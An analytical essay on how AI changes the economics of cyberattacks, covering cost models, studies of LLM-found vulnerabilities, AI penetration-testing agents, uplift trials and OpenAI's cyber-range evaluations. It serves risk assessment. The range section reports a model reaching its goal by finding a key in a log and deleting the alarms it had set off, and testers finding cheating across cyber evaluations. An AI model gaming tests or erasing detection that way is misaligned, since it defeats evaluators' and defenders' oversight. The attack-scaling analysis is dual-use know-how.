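An attacker who wants money should attack a target if p × V > C, where p is the chance of success, V is what a success brings in and C is the cost of the attempt. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* states the same rule using the average gain over all attempts, including failures. The cost includes finding the target and turning access into money. Many technically feasible attacks fail this test. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing a bank password from the name of the customer's dog. This would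 sometimes work, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

Suppose the cost of an attempt, C, is $1,000 and one in ten attempts succeeds. Only targets worth more than $10,000 are then worth attacking. If automation cuts C to $100, that threshold falls to $1,000. How many targets this adds depends on how value is distributed. Herley pointed out that many kinds of value follow a power law, in which a few targets are worth a great deal and most are worth little. In a simple version, the number of targets worth at least a given sum is inversely proportional to that sum, so a tenfold fall in cost makes about ten times as many targets worth attacking.

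The total value of the profitable targets grows much more slowly than their number. In that version of the power law, targets worth $1,000 to $10,000 have the same combined value as those worth $10,000 to $100,000, and the same holds for each tenfold band above. If the largest target is worth $10m, the profitable range used to cover three such bands and now covers four, so there are ten times as many targets but their total value is only a third higher. Real targets may be distributed differently, and if small ones are more common than this, the total value rises faster. But the number of attacks can still rise much more than the losses.

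A lower cost per attempt also makes it easier to find profitable victims, because the attacker can afford to guess wrong more often. He usually can't tell directly which targets are profitable and has to judge from what he can see. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* works through a case in which one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker can afford 20 attempts for each success. He needs a visible feature that is 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the rest, and Herley doubted that many attackers could find one. If each attempt costs a tenth as much, the attacker can afford 200 attempts per success, and by the same formula the feature need only be 50 times more common.

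Attackers who don't want money, such as vandals or hostile states, don't need money mules or ransom negotiators. They have succeeded once the system is down or the files are stolen.

### Attacks that become profitable with AI

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two universities, applies this economics to language models. It assumes a competent criminal group that is short of money and staff time. It defines the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a vulnerability and building an exploit for it.

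That last cost hardly depends on how many users a program has, because someone has to understand the program before finding a flaw in it. An exploit for software with 10,000 users is cheaper than one for software with ten million, because popular software is better tested, but it isn't a thousand times cheaper. Criminals therefore concentrate on popular programs. Honest researchers do too, because they get paid and recognised for finding flaws in well-known products. Nobody has examined most other programs. Carlini and colleagues argued that a model could find easy flaws in these programs even if it couldn't match an expert on a well-defended system.

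The researchers tested this on 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. A Claude model from early 2025 read the code and reported possible flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked all 54 by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. The model could not yet build working exploits to confirm the flaws itself. Running it cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, not counting the labour of checking the 35 false reports. Only one of the developers they notified fixed the problem.

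The paper describes this as still too expensive for criminals. That seems to have been right at the time, because the skilled work had only moved from finding flaws to checking them. Models that can test their own findings would remove most of the checking too.

The paper's other experiments concerned what an attacker does after getting in. Ransomware gangs treat every victim the same way because studying each one would take too long. A model could read the stolen material and work out what each victim would pay most to protect. The test data were half a million emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional scanning tool found about 300 passwords in them, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. A language model found more than 600, with over 95% correct. A more capable model also worked out from context that one employee was having an affair.

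| Task on the Enron emails | Cost |
|---|---|
| Finding passwords with a conventional tool | $1.50 |
| Finding passwords with a cheap language model | $60 to $100 |
| Finding compromising personal information with a more capable model | Several thousand dollars |

In early 2025, reading an email with the cheap model cost between 0.01 and 0.02 cents. Herley's spam campaign earned about 0.0008 cents per email, so if personalising each message made it 4.5 times as effective, the spammer could afford to spend at most 0.003 cents extra on each one. The model cost several times that. AI was already far cheaper than a person but still too expensive to use on everyone, at least at spam's returns. A criminal who has already broken into a computer can afford to spend much more per victim, and Carlini and colleagues expected such attacks to become profitable as prices fell.

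They also argued that unreliability matters less in crime than elsewhere. If a model wrongly reports a flaw in 10% of cases, the attacker loses about 10% of the value. This holds for mistakes that nobody notices. But a failed attempt on a monitored network can alert the owner, who may then fix the flaw and warn others, so one failure could spoil several later attempts.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A ransomware crew has 200 working hours a week, and every member can do every job. Each successful attack takes 60 hours, including time lost on failed attempts. Eight of those hours go to extortion, which means negotiating the ransom and collecting it. The crew therefore completes 200 ÷ 60, or about 3.3, successful attacks a week.

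An AI system now takes over the other 52 hours of work on each attack. The crew still spends 8 hours per attack on extortion, so it can complete 25 attacks a week, 7.5 times as many as before. Even a model that could break into any network in a second would not raise that number unless the extortion also took less time.

No real system would work so smoothly. Suppose some runs fail, and each run, successful or not, takes the crew an hour of supervision to choose the target and deal with problems.

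| Arrangement | Crew hours per successful attack | Attacks a week | Compared with working by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything by hand | 60 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 52 hours automated | 8 | 25 | 7.5 times |
| One hour of supervision, no failures | 9 | 22.2 | 6.7 times |
| Supervision, one run in 4 succeeds | 12 | 16.7 | 5 times |
| Supervision, one run in 10 succeeds | 18 | 11.1 | 3.3 times |
| Supervision, one run in 52 succeeds | 60 | 3.3 | 1 |

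An hour of supervision per attempt makes little difference if the system is reliable, but it eliminates the gain from automation if the system is unreliable, because the crew also has to watch the failed attempts. An attacker who doesn't supervise could tolerate a much lower success rate.

Automation also adds computing costs. Suppose the crew values its time at $50 an hour and each run uses $500 of AI services. An attack by hand costs $3,000. If one run in four succeeds, each successful attack costs $600 in time and $2,000 in computing, or $2,600 in all. The cost per attack falls by only 13%, but the crew completes five times as many attacks in the same working hours. Automation helps this crew because it can buy more computing whenever it likes, which it can't do with trusted experts.

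If the price of computing then drops by 90%, an attack costs $800. Smaller victims become worth attacking, but the crew still completes 16.7 attacks a week, because computing didn't limit its output. A model can therefore change the cost of an attack without much changing the number a crew can complete, or the reverse.

Extortion is the next limit only because this crew wants money. A group that wants to cause damage can skip that step, so working by hand it spends 52 hours on each successful attack and completes 3.8 a week. With the AI system and the same one-in-four success rate, it spends four hours on supervision per successful attack and completes 50 a week, 13 times as many.

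### Finding the bottlenecks in real attacks

The figure of 52 hours is invented, and it is hard to find out how attackers really spend their time. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed attempt. It describes the main danger as AI causing a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on expertise. It suggests tracking that cost the way statisticians track inflation, by repeatedly pricing a fixed "basket" of typical attacks as models improve.

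They chose seven kinds of attack for the basket, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, based on more than 12,000 cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks and on Google's records of past incidents. They then listed what makes each kind difficult. In a zero-day attack, for example, the attacker has to find the flaw and keep it secret until using it. One difficulty in flooding a website with traffic is hiding where the traffic comes from, which helps the attacker avoid arrest.

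Rodriguez and colleagues then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks from 2010 onwards, such as WannaCry, SolarWinds and the Equifax breach, without AI. The experts estimated how many days a Google security expert of average skill would need for each phase, and what equipment would cost. The researchers converted the days into money at $500,000 a year, and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

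| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponisation (building the malicious software) | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Installation of a lasting foothold | 2 | 3% |
| Remote control of the infected machines | 3 | 6% |
| Carrying out the objective | 5 | 18% |

Preparation takes more than half of the cost, but the rest is spread over several phases, so automating a single phase does little to increase the number of attacks. If AI made weaponisation free, the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks, or 2.2 times as many if reconnaissance were free too. To multiply attacks by ten, AI would have to remove 90% of the cost, which would mean automating nearly every phase in the table. This is a good reason to test whole operations as well as single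 skills.

The calculation assumes that the attacker pays for every phase in each attack, which is wrong for malware. A gang can use the same malware on many victims, so weaponisation is a one-off cost, and the number of attacks depends on the work that each new victim requires. WannaCry, for example, spread by itself and had almost no cost per victim once it existed. The survey priced one repetition of each attack, so it can't separate one-off costs from costs per victim.

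The 10% rule also relies on each phase's share of the cost, which can differ from how much the phase limits the number of attacks. A phase might take 3% of the money and still hold up every attack because only one member of the group knows how to do it, while a phase that takes 36% may cause no delay if the attacker can hire more people for it. Cost shares are therefore a reasonable guide for a rich organisation that can hire whomever it needs, but a less reliable one for a small gang.

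The results may not apply to an ordinary ransomware gang, because the researchers chose these attacks for their exceptional impact and governments carried out several of them. The answers are also estimates by employees of one company. Two experts reviewed seven of the cases, and a single expert made the original estimate for each of the other six.

The remaining steps of the method are to build tests for the phases of an attack that take the most time, money or skill, and to measure how much a model reduces those requirements. In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues ran 50 such tests on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model that Google has since replaced, and it solved 11. Its success rate was highest at avoiding detection (40%) and low at exploiting vulnerabilities (about 6%). The researchers judged that AI was then mainly making attackers faster and more numerous without giving them new abilities.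 They didn't estimate the savings in dollars.

### What an AI hacker costs

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025) does include prices. The study tested AI agents and ten human professionals on the live network of a large university's computer science department, which had about 8,000 machines. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Each professional had up to ten hours and was paid $2,000. The researchers scored both the agents and the professionals on how serious the weaknesses they found were and how hard those weaknesses were to find and exploit.

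The researchers built a harness called ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises others that work on different targets at the same time, and a separate component checks the results. They ran it in two configurations for 16 hours each and scored the first ten hours. One configuration used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout, while the other used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for most of the work and a mix of models from different companies as supervisors.

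| | GPT-5 configuration | Mixed configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour | $18.21 | $59 |
| Total cost for 16 hours | $291 | $944 |
| Vulnerabilities reported | 11 | 11 |
| Reports that were valid | 55% | 82% |
| Rank among people and AI agents | 7th | 2nd |

For comparison, the researchers cited an average US salary for penetration testers of $125,034, or about $60 an hour. Their summary compares that $60 with $18 an hour for ARTEMIS and also reports that ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten people, but these two results come from different configurations. The configuration that beat nine people cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional, while the $18 configuration beat five.

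Hourly rates also don't account for how much work gets done, but the study's figures allow a rough estimate of the cost per valid vulnerability. Over ten hours, the cheap AI configuration found six valid vulnerabilities at about $30 each, and the expensive one found nine at about $66 each. The ten professionals submitted a total of 69 valid reports, counting duplicates, which comes to about $87 each at the salary rate. By this measure, AI was cheaper by a factor of only 1.3 to 3. The measure also counts trivial and critical flaws equally.

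The number of attacks may depend less on the price per hour than on how many hours an attacker can buy. Nobody can hire a hundred skilled intruders for a single evening, but running a hundred copies of the better configuration for ten hours would have cost about $59,000. Lin and colleagues consider this ability to add agents at will the main thing missing from earlier comparisons with people. A single ARTEMIS run had up to eight agents working at once. ARTEMIS immediately sent an agent to follow up each promising result, whereas one of the professionals noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

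ARTEMIS had more difficulty recognising where a weakness might be than exploiting it. When given hints about four vulnerabilities that people had found but its GPT-5 configuration had missed, it found all four. It was also bad at using graphical interfaces, which made it miss a critical flaw that 80% of the people found.

### What these prices leave out

ARTEMIS's prices cover only model usage. They exclude the researchers' labour in building the harness and the labour of the people who monitored the runs. A team member watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, while someone in the university's IT department monitored the network. This was for safety, and a criminal wouldn't bother with most of it. But if one professional had to watch each run, the labour would cost as much as the better configuration did.

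Detection is a bigger omission. The university's staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. An intruder who gets blocked has to start again, perhaps from a different machine with a different flaw, which raises the cost of a successful attack. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this, and that ten hours is short for a job that usually takes one to two weeks. The people and the agents also started with a student's account on the network, so the test skipped part of the work of gaining first access.

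Finding vulnerabilities is only part of an attack. The best professionals used what they found to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report a flaw and move on. The cost per completed operation would be a more useful measure. Tests on the UK government's simulated networks can provide it, but the figure has to include the cost of failed runs. It would still leave out the cost of extortion, untraceable servers and a way to receive money.

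Any such figure goes out of date quickly because token prices, the charges for each piece of text that a model reads or writes, change fast. Carlini and colleagues noted that by 2025 a small OpenAI model cost less than a hundredth of what the original GPT-4 had cost at launch, and was better at finding passwords in the Enron emails. But an attacker may prefer the newest and most expensive model, as the gap between the two ARTEMIS configurations suggests. Some attackers pay nothing because they use stolen AI accounts.

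The cost of human labour is also uncertain. An American tester's salary is a poor guide to what a criminal pays for skilled work in a country with lower wages, and if his labour is cheaper, AI saves him less. Falling prices may also help defenders, who can run the same agents on their own networks. Even where an attack becomes cheaper, it may earn less. Herley expected competition among attackers to eliminate the profits from automated attacks. When thieves can steal passwords in bulk and the number of mules stays the same, each password is worth less. A tenfold fall in the cost of breaking into companies could likewise lower the price of access to them, with most of the gain going to the people who can turn that access into money.

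## Scaling attacks and assisting an attacker: the difference

When attacks get cheaper, existing attackers can run more of them and new people can start. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, separate these effects by splitting the yearly harm from one kind of attack into four factors:

harm = A × n × p × L

A is the number of attackers, n is the number of attempts each one makes in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and L is the loss from each success. Assistance, or uplift, mainly raises A and p, because people who could not have attacked before can now try, and those who try make fewer mistakes. Removing a bottleneck raises n. With invented figures:

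| Situation | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Loss per success | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 10 | 10% | $100,000 | $10m |
| AI assists attackers | 300 | 10 | 15% | $100,000 | $45m |
| AI removes a bottleneck | 100 | 45 | 10% | $100,000 | $45m |

The harm is the same in the last two rows, but the police have to find 300 people in one and 100 in the other.

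Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage, and estimated how AI would change each factor. They attributed changes in harm to each factor in proportion to the logarithm of its growth. By this method, the tripling of attackers in the assistance row above would account for 73% of the change in harm, and the better success rate for 27%. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest driver in any of the nine models. The reasons given include a higher risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks.

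This result is only weak evidence that OpenAI's definition of High concentrates on the wrong factor. Most of the estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was prompted to play five different experts, and the researchers call the results illustrative. Nine human experts estimated one of the scenarios, ransomware against smaller companies, and expected a much larger increase in harm. For quantities such as the number of attempts, the model's figures were up to 70% lower than theirs. The estimates also concerned attackers with AI assistance, at skill levels defined by two sets of test tasks, so they are of limited use for judging a system that runs the whole operation.

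### Where the split fails

A system that needs no expert to run it lets its owner launch more attacks and also lets people launch attacks who never could before. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues more generally that tools which hide technical detail let opportunists with little experience carry out attacks, although few attackers seemed to be adopting AI at the time. Anthropic concluded from 832 cases of misuse on its own services that the old ways of telling high-risk from low-risk actors no longer work as well, partly because AI can link many steps of an attack.

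Large numbers of assisted novices are also a form of scale. A thousand novices who each attack once a month produce as many attacks as ten experts who each launch a hundred. Murray and colleagues calculate "volume uplift" by multiplying attackers by attempts, so the two cases count the same. A hospital under attack would have no reason to distinguish them either. Strictly, the novices are not scaling their attacks, because the number of people rises too, but they no longer need skilled people, who are the scarce input.

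Multiplying averages causes a further problem when the newcomers are bad at attacking. Suppose 900 novices with a 1% success rate join 100 experts with a 10% rate, and everyone makes the same number of attempts. The number of successful attacks nearly doubles, but the average success rate drops from 10% to 1.9%, which could be mistaken for better defense. It is safer to estimate the harm from each group separately and then add the estimates.

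The remaining difference is how many people must decide to commit a crime. A thousand novices must each make that decision, and each can get caught, whereas one operator with an automated system can go from ten attacks to a thousand by buying more computing power. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* plays down the danger from models that developers can withdraw from service, because someone will probably notice small-scale misuse before it becomes large. That is plausible for a growing number of novices, but less so for a single operator, who could scale up in an afternoon.

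### Why OpenAI asks a different question about biology

OpenAI's framework uses both ideas. A model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the subject. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyberattacks, and that definition doesn't specify who the attacker is.

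Researchers can test the biology wording directly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models were over 17% accurate on computer-based tasks, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet.

OpenAI does not explain why the two questions differ, but the harms it lists beside them suggest a reason. For biology, it fears that terrorist attacks by non-state groups will become more likely and more frequent. One such attack could kill thousands of people, so L is enormous, and the main protection has been that hardly anyone who wants to carry out an attack knows how. The danger is in raising A from almost nothing, and it hardly matters whether the same person could attack twice. In cybersecurity, plenty of people already know how to attack, but a typical attack does so much less damage than OpenAI's threshold for severe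 harm that it would take a great many attacks to reach it.

Cyberattacks are also easier to multiply than laboratory work, which needs people, materials and time for every attempt. A program that can run one intrusion can run a thousand at once on rented computers. In the biology row, automation appears only at the Critical level, for a model connected to equipment that completes the production of a threat "without human intervention".

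The contrast does not hold if a single cyberattack could do severe harm, for instance by disabling a power grid. An attacker would then need to succeed only once, as with a biological attack, and helping one capable team could matter more than enabling many extra ransomware attacks.

### "Meaningfully assist"

OpenAI's post *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025) describes the High cyber level differently from the framework. In the post, a model is High if it can build remote exploits that work on well-defended systems through flaws their makers don't know about. It is also High if it can "meaningfully assist" with complicated, hard-to-detect intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

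The part about exploits is stricter than the framework, which requires only "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, not well-defended targets. The part about intrusions is an uplift test, worded much like the biology row, and doesn't mention automation or bottlenecks. A model that helped one skilled team sabotage one factory would qualify, even if the total number of attacks worldwide stayed the same. On this reading, OpenAI was using a different standard from the one it had published and hadn't amended the framework.

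The two texts can reasonably be read as consistent. The framework's wording leaves room for assistance as well as automation. Complex, stealthy intrusions take more skilled time than any other kind, so help with them saves attackers the input that is scarcest. OpenAI was also explaining why it would plan as though each new model might be High, and a broad description suits that purpose.

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* covered the post and included both interpretations. Its warning concerned A, since it said the models could significantly expand the number of people able to carry out attacks. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the deciding factor was the models' ability to work for extended periods, which has more to do with n. He added that defenders would catch the resulting brute-force attacks "pretty easily".

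The texts can be reconciled only if the assistance is so great that the time of skilled people no longer limits the number of attacks. "Meaningfully assist" sets a much lower bar than "removes". The post is best read as a loose, cautious summary, and the framework should take precedence where the two would lead to different conclusions about a model.

### Testing people with AI, and testing AI alone

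Researchers measure uplift by giving the same tasks to people with and without AI, ideally assigned at random, and comparing the results. They measure automation by running the AI on its own. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement, which the evidence does not always show.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, commissioned the most direct trial in cybersecurity from the research organisation RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) recruited 157 people at different skill levels and gave half of them access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants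 attempted three attack chains, which are sequences of tasks that together make up a whole operation.

In most comparisons, AI access made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed the challenges. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not statistically significant either. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to carry on.

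A null result in a trial of this size does not rule out a moderate effect. The models also refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants needed three or more further attempts. A criminal with an unrestricted model might have gained more.

RAND later gave the same challenges to AI agents in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), using Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming work, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. People with chatbots had almost never solved the harder challenges, though they had eight hours. The researchers' instructions to the agents contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process froze.

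Anyone who had relied on the human trial to judge automation would have been badly wrong within months. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the person, because the agents also ran on newer models than the chatbots had. In at least one case, an AI model built on another model's earlier progress on the same target, which saved time and money. The targets also had no defenders to notice an intruder, and the RAND researchers want future tests to include some.

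These results also make an earlier judgement outdated. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 made the same distinction between assisting and executing, finding that AI could help at many steps but could not reliably carry out long attacks alone.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) tested AI both as an assistant to people and on its own, using the same 17 new challenges. The challenges came from a 24-hour "capture the flag" event at a university, in which players prove that they have solved a security puzzle by finding a hidden piece of text. The researchers gave 41 of the 95 players an AI assistant and recorded what they asked it. During the contest, they also ran 12 combinations of harness and model on the challenges without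 human players.

The best agent solved 12 of the 17 at a cost of $96.32 and would have come second overall. Many of the people did worse because they gave the assistant poor instructions and too little context. Their involvement was the bottleneck, so a test of people with AI would have understated what the AI could do alone.

The agent also did better with human help. Its developers went back to the five challenges it had failed, let a person intervene occasionally, and solved two more, enough for first place. On one of them, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen, and a person told it to read the code instead. The developers knew their agent well and were no longer competing in the event, so other people might not do as well. Even so, testing the agent alone would not have shown what it could achieve with a few minutes of expert attention.

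The evidence on who benefits most from assistance is mixed. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) tested 24 novices and 24 experts at reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its original source code. Each person worked on two programs, with AI help on one chosen at random. The researchers measured how well people understood each program and how long they took. With AI, the novices' rate of comprehension roughly doubled and matched the experts'. The experts gained very little, and false answers from the AI sometimes set them back, particularly when looking for vulnerabilities. Understanding a program is only one part of attacking it, so the result doesn't show that novices could carry out attacks as well as experts.

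A much larger contest suggests the opposite. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day event run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 of 1,078 teams used AI agents. Experienced teams did considerably better with AI, and less skilled teams did worse. The teams that used agents may have differed from the rest in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The finding could still hold for agents, because someone using an agent has to notice when it is going wrong, whereas the help in the reverse-engineering study came from buttons for specific jobs, such as summarising code. In the university contest, too, skilled players wrote better instructions, while beginners tended to keep asking until an answer looked right. Some players who knew little about security but a lot about AI still scored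 well.

Uplift trials are also getting harder to run. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests in chemistry and biology, warns that search engines now include AI, and that people in the group without AI may use it at home. Either would make uplift look smaller than it is. Running agents on tasks that people have already done avoids this problem. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) takes this approach with the reverse-engineering programs, comparing agents with the best human performers. But this measures automation and can't show what a beginner would have managed with the agent's help.

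### Hard cases

At first, a model that teaches people to hack only assists attackers. It raises A and p, but each person it trains still has to spend skilled time on every attack. If it trained enough people, skilled time would no longer be scarce and the bottleneck would disappear, but this would take years and defenders would have warning. The RAND trial found this kind of help mainly at the start of an attack, which is far short of producing experts.

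Software that writes a million personalised phishing messages scales one stage of a crime. Murray and colleagues estimated that existing AI increased harm the most in their amateur phishing scenario. Whether this removes a bottleneck depends on what the message is for. If it asks the victim to send money, it is most of the attack, and the takings can grow until the thief runs out of ways to collect. If the aim is to get into company networks, someone still has to carry out the attack inside each one, so most of the stolen passwords will go unused.

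If a model makes an expert attacker ten times faster, she can complete ten times as many attacks in a week, just as she could if a machine did 90% of her work. The model is assisting her, and it has also scaled the number of attacks. Read literally, OpenAI's definition might exclude this case, because her time still limits the total. That would be a poor result, since the level is meant to catch a rise in the volume of attacks, and her victims are no better off than if the model had automated the work. Google's former threshold, a tenfold cut in costs or resources, would have covered this case. No trial described here found anything close to a tenfold gain for experts, but the trials tested chatbots and built-in helpers from 2025 or earlier.

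*Tipping the Scales* (2025) notes that the most powerful AI needs more and more computing power to run. If that continues, defenders may not be able to afford it for all their systems, while attackers can pay to use it on a few chosen targets. An ordinary gang with skilled members would gain nothing from an automated attack that cost more than their own labour. A government with plenty of money but few hackers it trusts could run far more operations than before. The same model therefore removes a bottleneck for the government but not for the gang, though lower prices could extend the benefit to the gang.

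Two worms, WannaCry in May 2017 and NotPetya in June, spread from computer to computer by themselves, without AI. Both used a leaked US National Security Agency exploit for a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March. WannaCry reached hundreds of thousands of machines within days.

Worms like these needed almost no labour per victim, but only because the attack was the same everywhere. WannaCry relied on one flaw, and the ransom was the same few hundred dollars for a home user as for a hospital. An AI system would be new if it could spread as widely while adapting its methods to each network, as a human intruder does. A model that could only turn a published exploit into another WannaCry would not remove a bottleneck that still existed in 2021. If the model found the flaw itself, it might qualify under OpenAI's separate criterion for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

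Criminals who write ransomware often rent it to others for a share of the ransoms. Many gangs can then use one programmer's work, which raises the number of attackers and saves each of them the time of writing their own. This market already provides both uplift and scale, so an AI model's contribution is what it adds for someone who could rent a working kit instead. A trial that compares people who have AI with people who have only a search engine may overstate that contribution.

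## Running a whole operation without a person: evidence from test networks

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it automates "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". Researchers test for this on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attack or defence, because they can't let an AI agent attack strangers' networks. In February 2026, OpenAI's best model for such work still failed three of 15 scenarios on a range with few defences. By December, two newer models had taken over a network that the UK government's testers had tried hard to secure.

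### Why puzzles are not enough

A cheaper test is the capture-the-flag puzzle, like those in the university contest. The player knows from the start that there is a flaw, that a person can find it, and that it is worth hours of effort. An intruder in a company's network knows none of this and has to choose which of many machines to spend time on. OpenAI acknowledges in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which gives test results for one of its programming models, that these puzzles cover only "pre-scripted attack paths and isolated technical skills".

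In April 2025, the training company Hack The Box compared AI and human teams on such puzzles. AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy ones, about as well as 403 human teams, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). But the human teams did far better on the final puzzles, which took several steps. Models have improved a lot since then, so the contest is useful only as a warning that skill at single steps doesn't guarantee skill at sequences of them.

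Part of the reason is that errors compound over many steps. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete a 32-step attack in only 19% of attempts (0.95³²). If it notices each failure and gets one more try, its success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and it completes the attack in 92% of attempts. Real steps aren't independent, and a failed try can lock an account or set off an alarm, but a lot still depends on whether the model can recover from its mistakes.

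A cyber range tests this ability. It also tests planning, because the agent gets an abstract goal, such as obtaining a particular file, and has to work out how to reach it. The agent has to chain weaknesses together, using what it gained on one machine to attack the next, and it gets no explanation when a step fails.

### Degrees of automation

An agent can run a cyber operation with varying amounts of human help. The table sorts the possibilities by what a person contributes after choosing the target.

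| What the person contributes | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | Suggests commands | The chatbots in RAND's trial with 157 people |
| Approval of each action | Chooses commands and runs them once approved | An agent that asks before every command |
| Help when the agent is stuck | Works alone the rest of the time | The contest agent that solved two more puzzles after a person stepped in |
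| A detailed plan | Works out and runs the commands | OpenAI's 2023 wording of the High level |
| An objective and a place to start | Plans and carries out the operation | The cyber ranges of OpenAI and the UK government |

Only the last row describes end-to-end automation. Even there, a person has built the harness, paid for the computing and chosen where the agent starts. An agent that starts inside the network or with a valid password skips the first stages of an intrusion, which can save a great deal of work.

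### OpenAI's own range

OpenAI introduced its range in April 2025 and has kept adding scenarios. It tested GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, on 15 of them. A typical scenario involved breaking into a web application, stealing credentials and using them to reach another machine. OpenAI gave the model 16 attempts at each scenario and counted it as passed if at least one succeeded. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 scenarios (80%), GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight (53%) and the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine.

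Some of the newly passed scenarios were demanding. In one, the model had to detect that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program, work out how it functioned and then exploit it. Earlier models had managed this only when testers told them exactly which places in memory to use. In another, the model had to control a machine over unreliable connections, which takes patience and a lot of guesswork.

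The three failed scenarios involved different tasks. In one, the model had to get past software that detects intruders and temporarily locks them out if they set off too many alarms. In another, it had to impersonate a trusted server and intercept other machines' traffic. In the last, it had to gain higher privileges through a messaging service. OpenAI's account of this last scenario is inconsistent. In its table, OpenAI credits GPT-5.2-Codex with solving it, but in its text, it credits GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI had also fixed an unintended flaw in the scenario, which may be why a stronger model did worse.

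The failure against detection software is the most relevant to OpenAI's definition, because hardened targets have such software. The model initially reached the goal in a way nobody had intended, by finding a key in a log file and using it to delete the alarms it had set off. After OpenAI closed that gap, the model kept trying similar tricks without success. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read the record of a successful run to be sure what it demonstrates.

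OpenAI acknowledged that its range did not yet represent a hardened target, where defences and monitoring might interrupt an attack. The networks also lacked the clutter that builds up over years of use, which made the best route easier to spot. OpenAI therefore regarded high scores as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

### What one success in 16 means

The 80% is the share of scenarios that the model completed at least once. OpenAI did not report the share of attempts that succeeded, which could be much lower. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the model's chance of completing a scenario at least once in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

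| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 4% | 48% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 25% | 99% |
| 50% | More than 99.9% |

A model that succeeded in one attempt out of ten on every scenario would be expected to pass about 12 of the 15, which is what GPT-5.3-Codex scored. By the same calculation, a success rate just under 5% would produce GPT-5.2-Codex's score. The jump from 53% to 80% could therefore reflect a rise from about one success in 20 attempts to one in ten. The true rates surely varied between scenarios and may have been far higher on the easy ones, but we can't determine them from the published scores.

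Failing a scenario is more informative than passing it. A model with a 17% success rate would fail 16 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so a model that fails all 16 attempts at a scenario probably has a lower success rate than that. The scoring rule is suited to ruling out a capability, and OpenAI used it that way, treating the passes as a reason it could no longer rule out the High level.

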